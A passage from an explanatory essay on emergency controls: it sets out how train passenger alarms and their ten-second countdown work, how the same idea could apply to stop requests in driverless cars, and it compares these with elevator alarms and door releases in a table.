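The design has a weakness when two people raise the alarm. Once the driver has acknowledged the first alarm, the system automatically acknowledges any others until staff have reset them all. If the first alarm is for a passenger who has fainted and the second is for a fire in another carriage, the second will not start a new ten-second countdown. The passenger near the fire will see the steady light that means the driver has acknowledged the alarm, although the driver may not have noticed the second alarm.

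Some urban trains have no driver to make the choice. CEN's *Railway applications* has a separate part for urban rail, in which the alarm can connect passengers to an operations control center. Staff there can see the whole line, but they can't smell smoke or look back along the train.

### The same sequence in a driverless car

A driverless car could use a version of the train's countdown. After a passenger pressed the stop button, the ADS would have ten seconds to show where it planned to pull over. If it didn't, a separate circuit would apply the brakes. At 25 miles per hour, the car would travel about 112 meters in those ten seconds.

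An important difference is that a train driver is independent of whatever alarmed the passenger, while the ADS in a driverless car may be the cause. A faulty ADS could acknowledge the request and keep driving. The separate circuit would therefore have to measure the car's speed and apply the brakes if the car had not slowed within a set time, whatever the ADS reported.

Such a circuit would be reliable partly because it was simple, but a simple circuit could not distinguish a side street from a freeway. If it stopped the car in a fast lane, it could kill the passenger who had asked for help. Designers could add a map and sensors so that it stopped the car in a better place, but the more the circuit shared with the ADS, the more likely both would be to fail at the same time. Designers would have to weigh the two risks with the cost-benefit test, using failure rates that nobody outside the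 companies has.

The manual brake controls requested by motor vehicle administrators would avoid the false acknowledgement, but a passenger who braked by hand could still stop in the same fast lane. The train alarm suggests that designers can vary the response by situation, as long as the car can reliably tell the situations apart.

The table compares the train alarm with three other controls. The car door release is the mechanical kind.

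| Control | Who may use it | What it does | Who can veto it | What powers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train passenger alarm | Anyone on board | Brakes at once at a platform; elsewhere alerts the driver and brakes after about 10 seconds without a response | The driver, but at a platform only after the train has stopped | The train's systems; if the alarm system fails, using it applies the brakes directly |
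| Elevator alarm | Anyone in the car | Calls for help but does not move the car | Nobody, though the call may go unanswered | Electricity, usually with a backup battery |
| Mechanical car door release | Anyone who can find and reach it | Opens the latch | Nobody, though a crash may jam the door | The person's hand |
| Driverless car's stop request | Any passenger | Asks the ADS or remote staff to stop the car | The ADS, which chooses when and where to stop | The car's electrical system, plus a wireless link if the request goes to staff |
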